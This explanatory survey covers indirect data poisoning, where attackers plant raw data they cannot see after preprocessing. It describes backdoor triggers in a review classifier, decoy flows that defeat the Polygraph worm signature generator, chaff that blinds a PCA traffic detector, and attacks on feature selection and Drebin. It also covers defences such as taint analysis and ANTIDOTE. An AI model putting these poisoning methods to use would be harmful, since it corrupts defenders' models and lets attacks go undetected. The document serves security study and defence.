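# Indirect data poisoning by attackers who cannot see the preprocessed training data

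## What indirect poisoning is and what the attacker does not see

Indirect data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the raw data used to build its training set. The attacker alters or adds items at the source, such as a web page or a stream of network traffic, and waits for the developer to collect them. The developer then cleans and converts the data in steps the attacker does not control, and the attacker cannot access the finished training set. The attack succeeds only if the planted data survives this processing in a form that can still affect the model as intended.

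### From a web page to a training example

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, called the training data. In supervised learning, which most poisoning research studies, every example has a label, the answer the model should give.

Raw data is rarely in a form that an algorithm can train on. Preprocessing is everything a developer does to the data before training: extracting text from web pages, resizing images, computing numerical features, filtering, removing duplicates, and splitting text into short units called tokens. The pipeline is the sequence of collection and preprocessing steps, and its output is the preprocessed data.

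Suppose a shop wants to train a model to tell satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones, and gathers reviews from public websites. One page holds a menu, two advertisements, a one-star rating and the sentence "The kettle LEAKED on day one!!" An extraction step keeps only the rating and the sentence. A text filter converts the sentence to lower case and removes the punctuation, which leaves "the kettle leaked on day one". The review then passes a check for duplicate text and a filter that removes anything under five words. A tokenizer replaces each word with a number, and the single star becomes the label "negative". The algorithm trains only on these six numbers and the label.

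Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three aims. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's overall error rate, while a targeted attack makes it fail on particular inputs chosen by the attacker. A backdoor attack teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a patch of pixels or, in face recognition, a pair of sunglasses. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model then behaves normally except on inputs that contain the trigger. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has corrupted, so a thousand poisoned reviews give a rate of 10% in a set of ten thousand but 0.01% in a set of ten million.

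### The definition and what became of it

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) divided the poisoning of training inputs into direct and indirect kinds. In direct poisoning, the attacker puts corrupted points directly into the training set. One of their examples is an attack by Kloft and colleagues on an anomaly detector that flags any input too far from the average of recent data. Well-chosen insertions gradually shift the average, and because the model is so simple, linear programming can find the best points to insert. In another example, Biggio and colleagues searched for the points that most increase the errors of a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. Both attacks work directly on the numbers from which the model learns.

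In the same survey, indirect poisoning means an attack by adversaries with "no access to the pre-processed data", who have to corrupt the training data "before its pre-processing". Papernot and colleagues gave two examples. One attack used noise traffic to mislead a generator of worm signatures, and the other targeted feature selection, the step that decides which measured properties a model will use.

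Here, "pre-processed" data means data that has already been processed, though the word could also mean data that nobody has processed yet. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft vocabulary for the field released by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in October 2019, repeats the definition almost word for word but removes the ambiguity by specifying pre-processed data "used by the target model". Papernot and colleagues had distinguished between direct and indirect poisoning only for attacks on training inputs. The NIST draft applies the distinction to all poisoning and counts tampering with the learning algorithm as direct poisoning.

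The glossary of the same draft defines indirect poisoning more loosely, as manipulating data before any preprocessing, with no condition on the attacker's access. An employee who could edit the finished training set but chose to plant a web page instead would be an indirect poisoner under the glossary's definition but not under the one in the body of the draft.

NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 in favour of a new taxonomy, and seems to have dropped the distinction. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls. Its index of attacks, chapter on poisoning predictive models and glossary contain no entry for direct or indirect poisoning. The index does list "indirect prompt injection", but that is an attack on a generative model already in use, through outside material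 that the model reads. Some authors use "indirect data poisoning" differently, to mean teaching a model a behaviour that never appears in its training data.

### Three kinds of missing access

"Access" in the 2016 definition covers the ability to write to the preprocessed data, the ability to read it, and knowledge of the pipeline that produced it. An attacker may have some of these without the others. Elsewhere in their survey, Papernot and colleagues distinguish read access, which lets an attacker imitate a model, from write access, which lets an attacker corrupt it. Knowledge of the pipeline gets less attention. Cinà and colleagues list the training data, the model and the test data as the things an attacker may know about, but do not list preprocessing separately. Vassilev and colleagues come closer to including it, noting that an attacker with partial knowledge may know the feature representation,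 which is how the developer turns raw items into numbers. They add that this assumption matters in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where feature extraction comes before training.

The difficulty of an attack varies a good deal with what the target publishes. If a research group publishes both its dataset and its code, an outsider can read the preprocessed data and knows the pipeline, and lacks only the ability to edit the data. If a company publishes its filtering code but keeps its data private, the outsider knows how the data is filtered but can't read it. If a company publishes neither, the outsider has to guess.

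One kind of access can partly make up for another. An attacker who has the raw data and the code can run the code to get the preprocessed data. Someone who can compare raw pages with their processed versions can work out many of the steps in between. But some steps depend on the whole collection. For example, whether deduplication deletes a planted page depends on what other pages the developer gathered, and the attacker may have no list of those.

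An attacker who poisons data indirectly may still know the training data and the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify the attack on worm signatures, the standard example of indirect poisoning, as a white-box attack, meaning that they assume the attacker has full knowledge of the training algorithm, the feature representation, the training datasets and the model. On their account, the attacker lacked only write access.

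Indirect attacks also differ in how the raw data reaches the developer. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes passive manipulation, where an outsider leaves corrupted data on the web for harvesting bots to find, from active manipulation, where the outsider can send samples directly to whoever is assembling the data, for example by emailing a spam filter. Both are indirect if the recipient processes the data after it arrives, but an active attacker can be fairly confident that it did arrive.

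### The problem stated formally

Goldblum and colleagues write poisoning as an optimization problem on two levels. In simplified notation:

> choose *P* to minimize *J*(*θ*), where *θ* = train(*D* ∪ *P*)

*P* is the poison, which the attacker picks from a set of allowed changes, and *D* is the clean data. The function train returns the parameters *θ* that fit the combined data. *J* is the attacker's loss, which is small when the model does what the attacker wants. This nested problem is hard because the attacker can judge a candidate *P* only by working out what a model trained on it would learn. Papernot and colleagues note that the search takes a lot of computation, since some methods train a new model for every candidate point.

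The formula has no place for a pipeline, and *P* enters training exactly as the attacker wrote it. An indirect attacker chooses a raw item *r* instead. The pipeline *g* either drops *r* or turns it into *g*(*r*), and the model trains on *g*(*r*). With *R* for the clean raw data, the problem becomes:

> choose *r* to minimize *J*(*θ*), where *θ* = train(*g*(*R* ∪ {*r*}))

Here *g* acts on the whole collection, because of steps such as deduplication. An attacker who knows *g* and *R* can attack in much the same way as before, though filters make this harder. Many poisoning methods improve an item in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss, but a filter that either keeps or deletes a document provides no such direction.

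An attacker who is unsure of *g* has to do well on average. Let *q*(*g*) be the probability that the attacker gives to each pipeline the developer might be using. The attacker's problem is then:

> choose *r* to minimize the sum, over all *g*, of *q*(*g*) · *J*(train(*g*(*R* ∪ {*r*})))

Attacks on finished models are a precedent. Papernot and colleagues describe attackers who cannot set a model's input values directly and therefore need disturbances that are "preserved by the data pipeline". In one such experiment, by Kurakin and colleagues, an object-recognition model still misclassified doctored images after the researchers had printed them and photographed the prints. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues lists a general method of this sort, expectation over transformation, which optimizes an input over a chosen distribution of changes, such as changes in angle or viewpoint. The last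 formula applies the same idea to training data, but it takes more computation because each trial involves a training run as well as a transformation.

In practice, attackers estimate such quantities on a surrogate, a stand-in for whatever they cannot see. According to Cinà and colleagues, in most poisoning attacks without full knowledge of the target, the attacker collects a substitute dataset, trains a substitute model, prepares the poison against it and hopes that the effect carries over. It does not always carry over. Goldblum and colleagues cite a benchmark in which one family of attacks proved brittle once the victim's architecture and training settings were unknown. They also describe MetaPoison, which prepares poisoned images against many models at once. It worked against Google's commercial AutoML service but needed many graphics processors to run efficiently. Attackers can also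 use a surrogate for the preprocessing pipeline, but its accuracy depends on how well they guess the steps.

### A trigger that vanishes and a trigger that stays

Suppose an attacker wants to plant a backdoor in the shop's review model so that it will classify any complaint containing a certain trigger as positive. The attacker posts complaints on a review site, puts the trigger in each one, and gives each five stars so that the pipeline will label it "positive".

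If the trigger is a verb in capitals, as in "The kettle LEAKED on day one", the text filter removes it by converting the sentence to lower case. The item stays in the training data, but its text now looks like an honest complaint and only its label is wrong. A few mislabelled complaints do little damage. Papernot and colleagues report that random label changes were enough to degrade support vector machines when the attacker flipped about 40 per cent of the labels.

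Now suppose the trigger is the rare word "zarf", a holder for a coffee cup. The filter leaves the word intact in "The zarf kettle leaked on day one", and "zarf" appears in the training data only in reviews labelled positive. The filter even helps the attacker a little, because it turns "Zarf", "ZARF" and "zarf!" into the same token. The trigger in use must normally match the one in training exactly, as Cinà and colleagues note, but if the shop runs new reviews through the same filter, any of these spellings will match.

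A different filter would reverse the result. Suppose the attacker considers three pipelines possible and scores each trigger from 0 (no backdoor) to 1 (a reliable backdoor). The third trigger is an odd phrase made of common words. It passes every filter, but honest customers sometimes write it, which weakens the association, so it scores 0.7 under all three pipelines.

| Trigger | No text cleaning (probability 30%) | Lower case, no punctuation (50%) | The same, then drop texts with uncommon words (20%) | Average score |
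|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Rare word | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Odd phrase | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The rare word is the better choice only if the attacker puts the chance of a vocabulary filter below 30 per cent. Above that, the more ordinary phrase is better. An attacker who knew the pipeline would need the ordinary phrase only if the filter was in place.

### What has to hold for the attack to work

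Four assumptions are the minimum.

1. The developer will collect from a source that the attacker can write to. This is easiest to count on when a system keeps learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues list three real incidents, involving Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and in each of them the system went on updating itself from material that outsiders sent in.

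2. The planted content survives every preprocessing step in a form that still serves the attacker. The capitals in the kettle review show why "in a form" belongs in the condition.

3. Enough planted items survive. What counts is the poison rate after preprocessing, which may be lower or higher than the rate in the raw data. If 1 per cent of the raw items are poisoned, and a quality filter keeps half of those but only a tenth of the clean ones, the poison rate rises to nearly 5 per cent. If the filter keeps a fiftieth of the poisoned items instead, the rate falls to about 0.2 per cent. How much is enough depends on the aim. Papernot and colleagues cite a theorem by Kearns and colleagues under which no learning algorithm can keep its error to a level *ε* unless the corrupted share stays at or below *ε*/(1 + *ε*), or about 9 per cent for an error of one in ten. That limit concerns overall accuracy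 against a worst-case attacker, and it does not settle how few examples a backdoor needs.

4. The effect lasts through later training. Developers often train a model on a large general collection and afterwards fine-tune it on a smaller one, which may be clean. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on the first stage that persist through clean fine-tuning. The evidence points the other way in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model together: most backdoors there fade, Vassilev and colleagues report, if the compromised devices stop taking part regularly.

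A backdoor adds a fifth requirement. The attacker or someone else has to get the trigger into the finished model's inputs, which are also preprocessed. If a shop trained on uncleaned text but lowercased every new review, its model would have a working backdoor triggered by capital letters, but nobody could activate it.

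## Noise traffic against worm signature generators

A computer worm is a program that copies itself across a network, usually by exploiting a flaw in server software. In the early 2000s, network operators defended against worms with signatures, byte patterns that occur in a worm's traffic and rarely in other traffic. An intrusion detection system searches incoming traffic for these patterns and can block whatever matches. Security experts wrote the signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a worm's release, and a fast worm could spread widely in that time. Researchers therefore built programs that learned signatures from captured traffic. Papernot and colleagues illustrated indirect poisoning with an attack on one of these programs, Polygraph.

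### How Polygraph learned a signature

Earlier signature generators looked for one long string that every copy of a worm contained. A polymorphic worm has no such string, because it encrypts its code differently for each victim. Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out in *Polygraph* (2005) that some bytes still have to stay the same. They examined more than fifteen software flaws and found that nearly all could be exploited only with certain fixed bytes, such as the keywords that steer a server to the faulty code. Each fixed piece is short and may turn up in innocent traffic, but several together are distinctive. For a polymorphic version of the Lion worm, which attacked name servers, the best single string matched 0.0023% of the innocent flows (a flow is the data sent over one connection) in a test trace. A signature that required two short strings matched none.

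Polygraph first uses a flow classifier to reassemble network packets into flows and sort them into suspicious and innocuous pools. It then extracts tokens, byte strings that occur in some minimum number of suspicious flows, and discards the rest of each flow. An outsider can send traffic to the network but cannot edit the pools or the tokens.

From the tokens, Polygraph builds three types of signature:

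- A conjunction signature is the set of tokens that occur in every suspicious flow. New traffic matches if it contains all of them, in any order.
- A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order.
- A Bayes signature gives each token a score, the logarithm of its frequency in the suspicious pool divided by its frequency in the innocuous pool. New traffic matches if the scores of its tokens add up to more than a threshold. Polygraph sets the threshold to catch as many suspicious flows as it can while keeping false positives, the innocent flows that match, below a chosen limit.

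A single stray flow in the suspicious pool can ruin the first two types, since their tokens must occur in every flow. Polygraph therefore sorts the suspicious flows into clusters. Each flow starts in its own cluster. For every pair of clusters, Polygraph finds the tokens their flows share and counts the innocuous flows that contain all of those tokens. It repeatedly merges the pair with the lowest count, and stops when any further merger would produce a signature that matches too much innocuous traffic. Each cluster of at least three flows then yields a signature. The procedure is greedy and never undoes a merger.

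Newsome and colleagues tested this design by mixing five worm flows with up to fifty innocent flows drawn at random from real traffic. The clustered signatures detected every worm flow even when 91% of the pool was noise. The Bayes signatures detected every worm flow with up to 80% noise, but none above that level, because Polygraph ignored tokens found in fewer than a fifth of the suspicious flows.

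### Decoys that look as suspicious as the worm

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) replaced the random noise with noise designed to mislead. In this attack, the worm sends one or more decoy flows to each machine to which it sends a copy of itself. A decoy does not have to exploit anything, so the attacker can fill it with almost any bytes.

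The decoys must first get past the flow classifier and into the suspicious pool. Perdisci and colleagues considered four kinds of classifier and argued that the same decoy would pass them all:

- A honeynet is a network of bait machines with no legitimate visitors, so it treats everything it receives as suspicious.
- A double honeynet lets a worm infect a first layer of bait machines and records what they send out, which includes new decoys.
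- A port-scan detector flags any machine that probes many unused addresses, and from then on treats all traffic from that machine as suspicious.
- A byte-frequency classifier looks for unusual proportions of byte values, which a decoy can copy from the worm by using the same bytes in a shuffled order.

The attacker did not need to estimate the probability of each pipeline in the earlier formula, because one raw item worked for all four.

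### Three worm flows and three decoys

Suppose every request to a server begins with "GET", and the worm works only if its request also contains "ZQ". The rest of each worm flow is random filler. Each decoy contains "GET" and two five-letter strings copied from the filler of its own worm flow, such as "mopak" and "tirul", but not "ZQ". The copied strings differ between worm flows. Polygraph now has six suspicious flows and compares the possible ways to merge them.

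| Flows merged | Tokens they share | Matches per 100,000 innocent flows |
|---|---|---|
| Any two worm flows | GET, ZQ | 7 |
| Worm flow 1 and its own decoy | GET, mopak, tirul | 0 |
| Worm flow 1 and another flow's decoy | GET | nearly all |
| Any two decoys | GET | nearly all |

Polygraph should merge two worm flows and keep "ZQ", but it selects the merger with the fewest false positives. It therefore pairs worm flow 1 with its decoy and drops "ZQ", which the decoy lacks. It pairs the other two worm flows with their decoys for the same reason. Merging any two of these pairs would leave only "GET", so the process stops with three clusters of two flows each. Because a cluster needs at least three flows, Polygraph publishes no signature. With two decoys per worm flow, the clusters would be large enough, but their signatures would consist of filler strings that no later copy of the worm contains.

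The generator favors the copied strings because they are longer. If each byte of a token has the same probability *p* of appearing in an innocent flow, and the bytes are independent, a signature with *n* bytes matches an innocent flow with probability *p*^*n*. In the example, the copied strings contribute ten bytes and "ZQ" only two. The result still depends partly on luck, since two worm flows may share enough filler to make their merger look equally good.

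### Moving the Bayes threshold out of reach

Bayes signatures are generated without clustering, and they would still include "ZQ", because it occurs in half of the six flows. Five decoys for each worm flow would push it below the one-fifth cutoff, but Perdisci and colleagues found a method that needs only one or two. They chose strings that occur in roughly 5 to 20% of ordinary web requests, such as "shockwave-flash", cut them into overlapping fragments, and scattered the fragments through the decoys. Each fragment becomes a token with a modest score. An innocent request that contains the whole string contains every fragment, so all of their scores count toward its total.

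One of the published signatures shows this effect. The two bytes that identify the worm score about 8.5, and its other listed tokens add less than 0.5. The eleven listed fragments of "shockwave-flash" add up to about 15.6. Any threshold low enough to detect the worm therefore also flags innocent requests that mention the Flash player.

### Results at 50% and 67% noise

Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They used web requests recorded on an academic network in late 2004, with 100,459 flows in the innocuous pool, and simulated a polymorphic worm that attacked the Apache web server. A correct signature would have matched 0.007% of the innocuous pool.

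In one test of the Bayes signature, the suspicious pool held ten worm flows and ten decoys. At a threshold of 9.5, the signature caught every worm flow but also matched 11.74% of innocent flows. At any higher threshold, it missed every worm flow.

Perdisci and colleagues also measured how often the attack spoiled all three signature types at once, in tests with five worm flows and either five or ten decoys. They counted a Bayes signature as spoiled if it could catch the worm only by matching more than 1% of innocent flows. They ran the test 45 times with one pair of common strings and 20 times with another.

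| Signature type | First pair, 50% noise | First pair, 67% noise | Second pair, 50% noise | Second pair, 67% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three spoiled | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues concluded that 50% noise could prevent useful signatures "a majority of the times". That holds for most of the individual signature types, but the last row of the table is a better guide to the outcome, because Newsome and colleagues had advised generating all three types and using the best. By that measure, the attack succeeded less than half the time at 50% noise and more than half the time at 67%. Both noise levels are well below the 80% that Polygraph had tolerated, but the results are compatible because the earlier noise consisted of random web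 requests, which have no particular tokens in common with the worm.

The experiments covered only part of the pipeline. Perdisci and colleagues put the decoys straight into the suspicious pool without running a flow classifier, so they argued that the decoys would survive that step but did not measure it. The experiments also had no real victim, and automatic signature generators were not yet in wide use in 2006.

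### What the attacker had to know

The attacker needs to know how Polygraph merges clusters, which tokens it keeps, and how it adds up scores, all of which are described in the published paper. The attacker does not need to know which flow classifier is in use or see the collected flows, because a worm can make each decoy from its own latest copy.

To spoil the Bayes signature, the attacker must also know roughly how often certain strings occur in the innocuous pool. Perdisci and colleagues estimated these frequencies from 5,000 flows recorded on the same network that supplied the pool. They expected the frequencies to be similar elsewhere, since the traffic involved thousands of web servers, but they did not test the attack with an estimate from another network.

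Since the attacker could not read the collected flows, the white-box label in NIST's current taxonomy overstates what this attacker knew.

### The replies and whether they held

Perdisci and colleagues discussed two repairs. The first was to have Polygraph discard flows that contain the scattered fragments, but they had found around 300 usable strings in a small sample of traffic, and an attacker could switch between them. Filtering out every fragment of every candidate string would take a lot of computation and might remove tokens that real signatures need. The second was to let each byte of a flow count towards only one token, so that overlapping fragments could no longer inflate the flow's score. They thought an attacker could get around this by cutting several strings into pieces that don't overlap, though this would probably cause fewer false positives. They considered the flow classifier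 the real weakness.

Newsome, Karp and Song, who designed Polygraph, agreed about the classifier. In *Paragraph* (2006), they noted that dynamic taint analysis keeps decoys out of the suspicious pool. This technique runs the vulnerable server under observation and tracks whether incoming data takes control of it. A decoy never does, so it is never labelled a worm. The analysis makes the server much slower, so the designers envisaged using it only to label training data.

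But they also showed that correct labels are not enough. An attacker can put the misleading strings in the worm itself, where even a perfect classifier will accept them. Suppose there are 400 such strings and each copy of the worm includes each string with probability *p*. After Polygraph has collected *s* copies, about *m* of the strings will have appeared in all of them by chance and will enter the conjunction signature. A new copy matches only if it happens to contain all *m*:

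> share of new copies missed = 1 − *p*^*m*, where *m* = 400 · *p*^*s*

With *p* = 0.995 and 100 collected copies, *m* is about 242 and the signature misses about 70% of new copies. In a variant of the attack, every copy initially contains all 400 strings, and the attacker removes one each time an updated signature appears. Newsome and colleagues modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, in which every update reached all defenders instantly. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 machines before a correct signature stopped it, while a worm using the variant attack infected 330,000.

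Bayes signatures resisted both of these attacks but not a third, in which the worm flows carry some of the strings typical of one kind of innocent request. The attacker must guess how common those strings are in the innocuous pool, though Newsome and colleagues calculated that a wide range of guesses would work. Planting the strings in the pool beforehand makes the guess easier. In 2005, Newsome and colleagues had suggested filling that pool with traffic about a month old, so that an attacker who had just written a worm could not plant lookalikes in time. In 2006 they pointed out that an attacker can plant the strings before even finding a flaw to exploit.

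In *Hamsa* (2006), Li, Sanghi and colleagues constructed a case in which Polygraph's clustering fails with only 1% noise, and designed a rival algorithm with proven limits on its errors. But the limit on missed worm flows loosens as noise in the suspicious pool increases, so the guarantee still depends on the flow classifier. Newsome and colleagues added that the guarantee covers only the worm flows already collected, not later copies. In their test with 400 strings and 100 copies, Hamsa missed 5% of new copies, while Polygraph missed 70%.

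Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that, under common assumptions, an adversary can force any algorithm that learns signatures by extracting byte patterns to make at least a certain number of mistakes. Newsome and colleagues had already recommended more work on semantic analysis, which monitors the vulnerable program as it runs to identify the parts of a request that cause the exploit. This keeps strings that don't affect the exploit out of the signature. But semantic analysis is harder to deploy than a device that only reads passing traffic, because each monitoring point has to run the vulnerable software.

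## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

Perdisci and colleagues gave their attacker a fixed amount of knowledge. To measure how much a lack of knowledge weakens an attack, an experimenter has to withhold one kind of knowledge at a time and repeat the attack. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) named four things, with initials that spell FAIL, that an attacker may have in full or in part.

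- Features are the measured properties that the model uses. An attacker may know only some of them.
- Algorithm is the learning method, including its settings.
- Instances are the labelled training examples available to the attacker.
- Leverage is the set of features that the attacker can change.

Features, algorithm and instances cover what the attacker can read or work out, and leverage covers what they can modify. Knowing the features comes closest to knowing the preprocessing pipeline.

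### Extra traffic on a backbone network

An early study compared better and worse informed attackers on a backbone network, which carries traffic between sites called points of presence. The traffic from one entry site to one exit site is a flow, and may cross several links. A surge in one flow is hard to see on any single link, because each link carries many flows. Lakhina and colleagues therefore built a detector that examines all the links together. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. On Abilene, the backbone of the Internet2 research network, four directions captured most of the variation in link volumes.

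The detector treats those directions as normal. Let *y* be the latest link volumes, measured from their averages, and *Py* the part of *y* that lies along the normal directions. The detector raises an alarm if the remainder is too large:

> alarm if ‖*y* − *Py*‖² > *Q*

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied an attacker who wants to flood a victim with traffic without triggering the alarm. The operator retrains the PCA detector every week, so the attacker spends the week before the flood sending useless traffic (chaff) along the same flow. If the chaff makes the volumes on that flow's links vary enough, PCA includes the pattern among the normal directions, and only a small part of the flood falls outside them.

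The attacker cannot edit the table of link volumes, but most of the preprocessing does not hinder the chaff. The chaff can contain anything because the table holds only volumes. The main obstacle is that, before training the next detector, the operator removes any anomalies the current one has found. This cleaning could remove a sudden burst of chaff from the training data.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers. The uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. The locally informed attacker knows the current volume on the link where the chaff enters. It adds chaff only when that volume is above a chosen level, usually the average, and adds more when the excess is larger. The globally informed attacker knows the volume on every link, including future volumes, and can add chaff anywhere. It solves an optimization problem to find the chaff that permits the largest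 undetected flood. Rubinstein and colleagues considered this attacker unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the method. Because it can add chaff on more links than the other two, any advantage it has comes from that access as well as from its knowledge.

A simplified case with one link shows why local knowledge helps. If *y* is the existing traffic and *c* the chaff, the variance of their sum is:

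> Var(*y* + *c*) = Var(*y*) + Var(*c*) + 2 Cov(*y*, *c*)

Suppose the link carries 10 units half the time and 20 units the other half, which gives a variance of 25. An attacker who adds 2 units of chaff at random half the time raises the variance to 26, because the covariance between the chaff and the traffic is zero. An attacker who adds 2 units only when the link carries 20 sends the same amount of chaff on average but raises the variance to 36.

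Tests on Abilene network data in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) agreed with this reasoning. The data covered 54 links, with 2,016 five-minute measurements per week. Chaff, the extra traffic an attacker adds, made the detector miss more floods when it was timed to match busy periods than when it was random. The detector missed 4% of floods after training on clean data. Adding an average of 4% extra traffic to the affected links could double that rate, and adding 10% could raise it to 24%.

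An attacker could do better by increasing the chaff slowly over several weeks, so that each new detector accepts slightly more of it. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the Boiling Frog strategy. Weekly volume increases of 5% over three weeks gave a 50% chance of evading detection. The gradual increase also makes the detector less likely to flag the poisoning itself.

The paper's defence, also called ANTIDOTE, looks for directions that maximize the median absolute deviation instead of the variance, because outliers affect the variance more. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the data from their median. For the volumes 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If chaff turns the 12 into 40, the variance rises to about 150, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE also sets the alarm threshold with a Laplace distribution,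 which fits the large remainders in real traffic better than the original detector's bell curve.

In the 2009 evaluation, Rubinstein and colleagues found that all their poisoning schemes easily compromised the original detector, and moderate amounts of chaff brought it close to random guessing. ANTIDOTE limited evasion on nearly all flows, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. Giving PCA more normal directions did not help.

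### Replacing the training data with a surrogate

The network operator fixed in advance what to measure. Other pipelines use the training data to decide which measurements to keep, a step called feature selection, so poison can also change how they represent clean items. In the earlier notation, the pipeline *g* then depends on the raw item *r* that the attacker adds. Papernot and colleagues' second example of indirect poisoning was an attack on feature selection.

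Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested such attacks on a detector of malicious PDF files. Each feature was the number of times a certain keyword occurred in the file's internal structure, capped at 20. One of the selection methods was LASSO, which fits a weight *w*ⱼ for every feature *j* by solving:

> choose *w* and *b* to minimize (1/*n*) Σᵢ ½(*w* · *x*ᵢ + *b* − *y*ᵢ)² + *λ* Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

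*x*ᵢ holds the keyword counts of file *i*, *y*ᵢ is the file's label, *b* is a constant and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding keywords from the model. Ridge regression penalizes squared weights instead, and the elastic net combines the two penalties. LASSO selects features and trains the classifier in a single calculation, so the boundary between preprocessing and training is less clear than in Polygraph.

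The attacker starts with a few labelled samples and works out how a small change in one of them would shift the fitted weights. The attacker then moves the sample in the direction that most increases the model's loss, refits the model and continues with the next sample. Xiao and colleagues calculated this direction by assuming that the weights remain optimal while the sample moves, which turns the nested poisoning problem into a system of linear equations at each step.

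The experiments covered two levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge saw all 300 training files. An attacker with limited knowledge saw none of them and used 300 other files from the same collection as a surrogate. Both attackers knew the 114 keywords and the selection algorithm.

The results did not differ substantially with the attacker's level of knowledge. With a poison rate of 20%, or 75 added samples, the error of LASSO rose from about 2% to about 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random training samples and reversing their labels did much less damage.

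The choice of features changed at far lower poison rates. Xiao and colleagues compared the *k* most heavily weighted keywords before and after poisoning, using an index that corrects for chance:

> index = (*rd* − *k*²) / (*k*(*d* − *k*))

In this formula, *d* is the total number of keywords and *r* is the number that appear in both selections. Two random selections of 30 keywords out of 114 would share about eight, which gives an index of 0, while identical selections give 1. With a poison rate below 5%, or about 15 samples, LASSO's index fell almost to 0. Ridge regression resisted the poisoning better, perhaps because it spreads weight over more features and so gives each training sample less influence.

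This is good evidence that a surrogate can replace the exact training files, but the surrogate was nearly ideal. It was the same size as the training set and came from the same collection, and the attacker knew how the developer computed every feature. The attack also optimized keyword counts rather than PDF files. An outsider would still have to build files with those counts and get them into the collection with the intended labels.

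The two attackers are not always equally effective. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that some feature-selection problems are highly vulnerable to an attacker who sees the dataset but, with high probability, secure against one who does not. The proof uses LASSO and data that usually contain one "unstable" feature, which LASSO leaves out but would select after a few poisoned examples. An attacker who can inspect the data can find this feature. A surrogate dataset helps when it has the same weak points as the real one, as it apparently did for the PDF files, but helps much less when the weak point depends on the particular sample the developer collected.

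### StingRay and the cost of missing features

Xiao and colleagues wanted to raise the overall error rate. Suciu and colleagues gave their attacker the harder task of making a model misclassify one chosen target without noticeably harming its other predictions. The attacker could not alter the target or choose the poison's labels, which an antivirus service might assign in the case of a malware detector.

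They called their attack StingRay. Suppose the target is a malicious Android app that the attacker wants a detector to accept.

1. The attacker picks a benign app that resembles the target.
2. The attacker adds some of the target's features to it, such as the permissions it requests, but few enough that the app should still receive a benign label.
3. The attacker tests the altered app on a surrogate model and discards it if it does too much damage to other predictions.
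4. The attacker adds the app to the surrogate's training set, retrains the surrogate and repeats the process until the surrogate accepts the target or the attacker reaches a limit on poisoned apps.

Every poisoned app has a correct label. Together, they teach the detector to associate the target's features with benign apps.

The main test used Drebin, a detector that fits a linear boundary between benign and malicious apps using 545,333 yes-or-no features. Suciu and colleagues tried 1,717 attacks, each with at most 425 poisoned apps, or about 0.5% of the training set. They measured a perceived success rate on the attacker's surrogate and an actual success rate on the victim's model. An attacker with full knowledge and control of the features succeeded in 50% of attacks.

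Missing features reduced the attack's success by far the most. When the surrogate included only 60% of the features, the actual success rate fell to 12%. With 20% of the features, it fell to 3%, while the perceived rate was 79%. The attacker would have expected most of the failed attacks to work because the surrogate was such a poor copy of the real detector. Feedback from the real pipeline, for instance through public filtering tools, could expose such errors.

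Losing access to the training data had a smaller effect. An attacker who knew only a tenth of the training set succeeded 27% of the time. One who had none of the victim's examples, but had about half as many apps from the same source, succeeded 29% of the time. The loss was still much larger than Xiao and colleagues found, possibly because StingRay depends on particular benign apps near the target. Suciu and colleagues suggested that the poison is less effective if the victim's training set lacks those apps. An attack on overall accuracy does not depend on particular examples in this way, and Xiao and colleagues' problem had only 114 features.

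The attack's success rate fell somewhat less still when the attacker did not know the training algorithm. It was 33% when the surrogate used a different training method and 35% when it used different settings.

The results on images differed, showing no clear loss of success when the attacker knew less. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a neural network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. StingRay altered pictures slightly so that the network's internal representation of them moved closer to that of the target. The attack succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge, 63% with 39% of each image hidden from the attacker, and 71% with 66% hidden. Changes in the training data or the network's architecture produced rates between 62% and 70%. With 100 targets per test, a difference of five points could easily be chance. Neighbouring pixels often carry similar information, which may explain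 why a surrogate could do without many of them, whereas a hidden permission or function call in Drebin may have no substitute.

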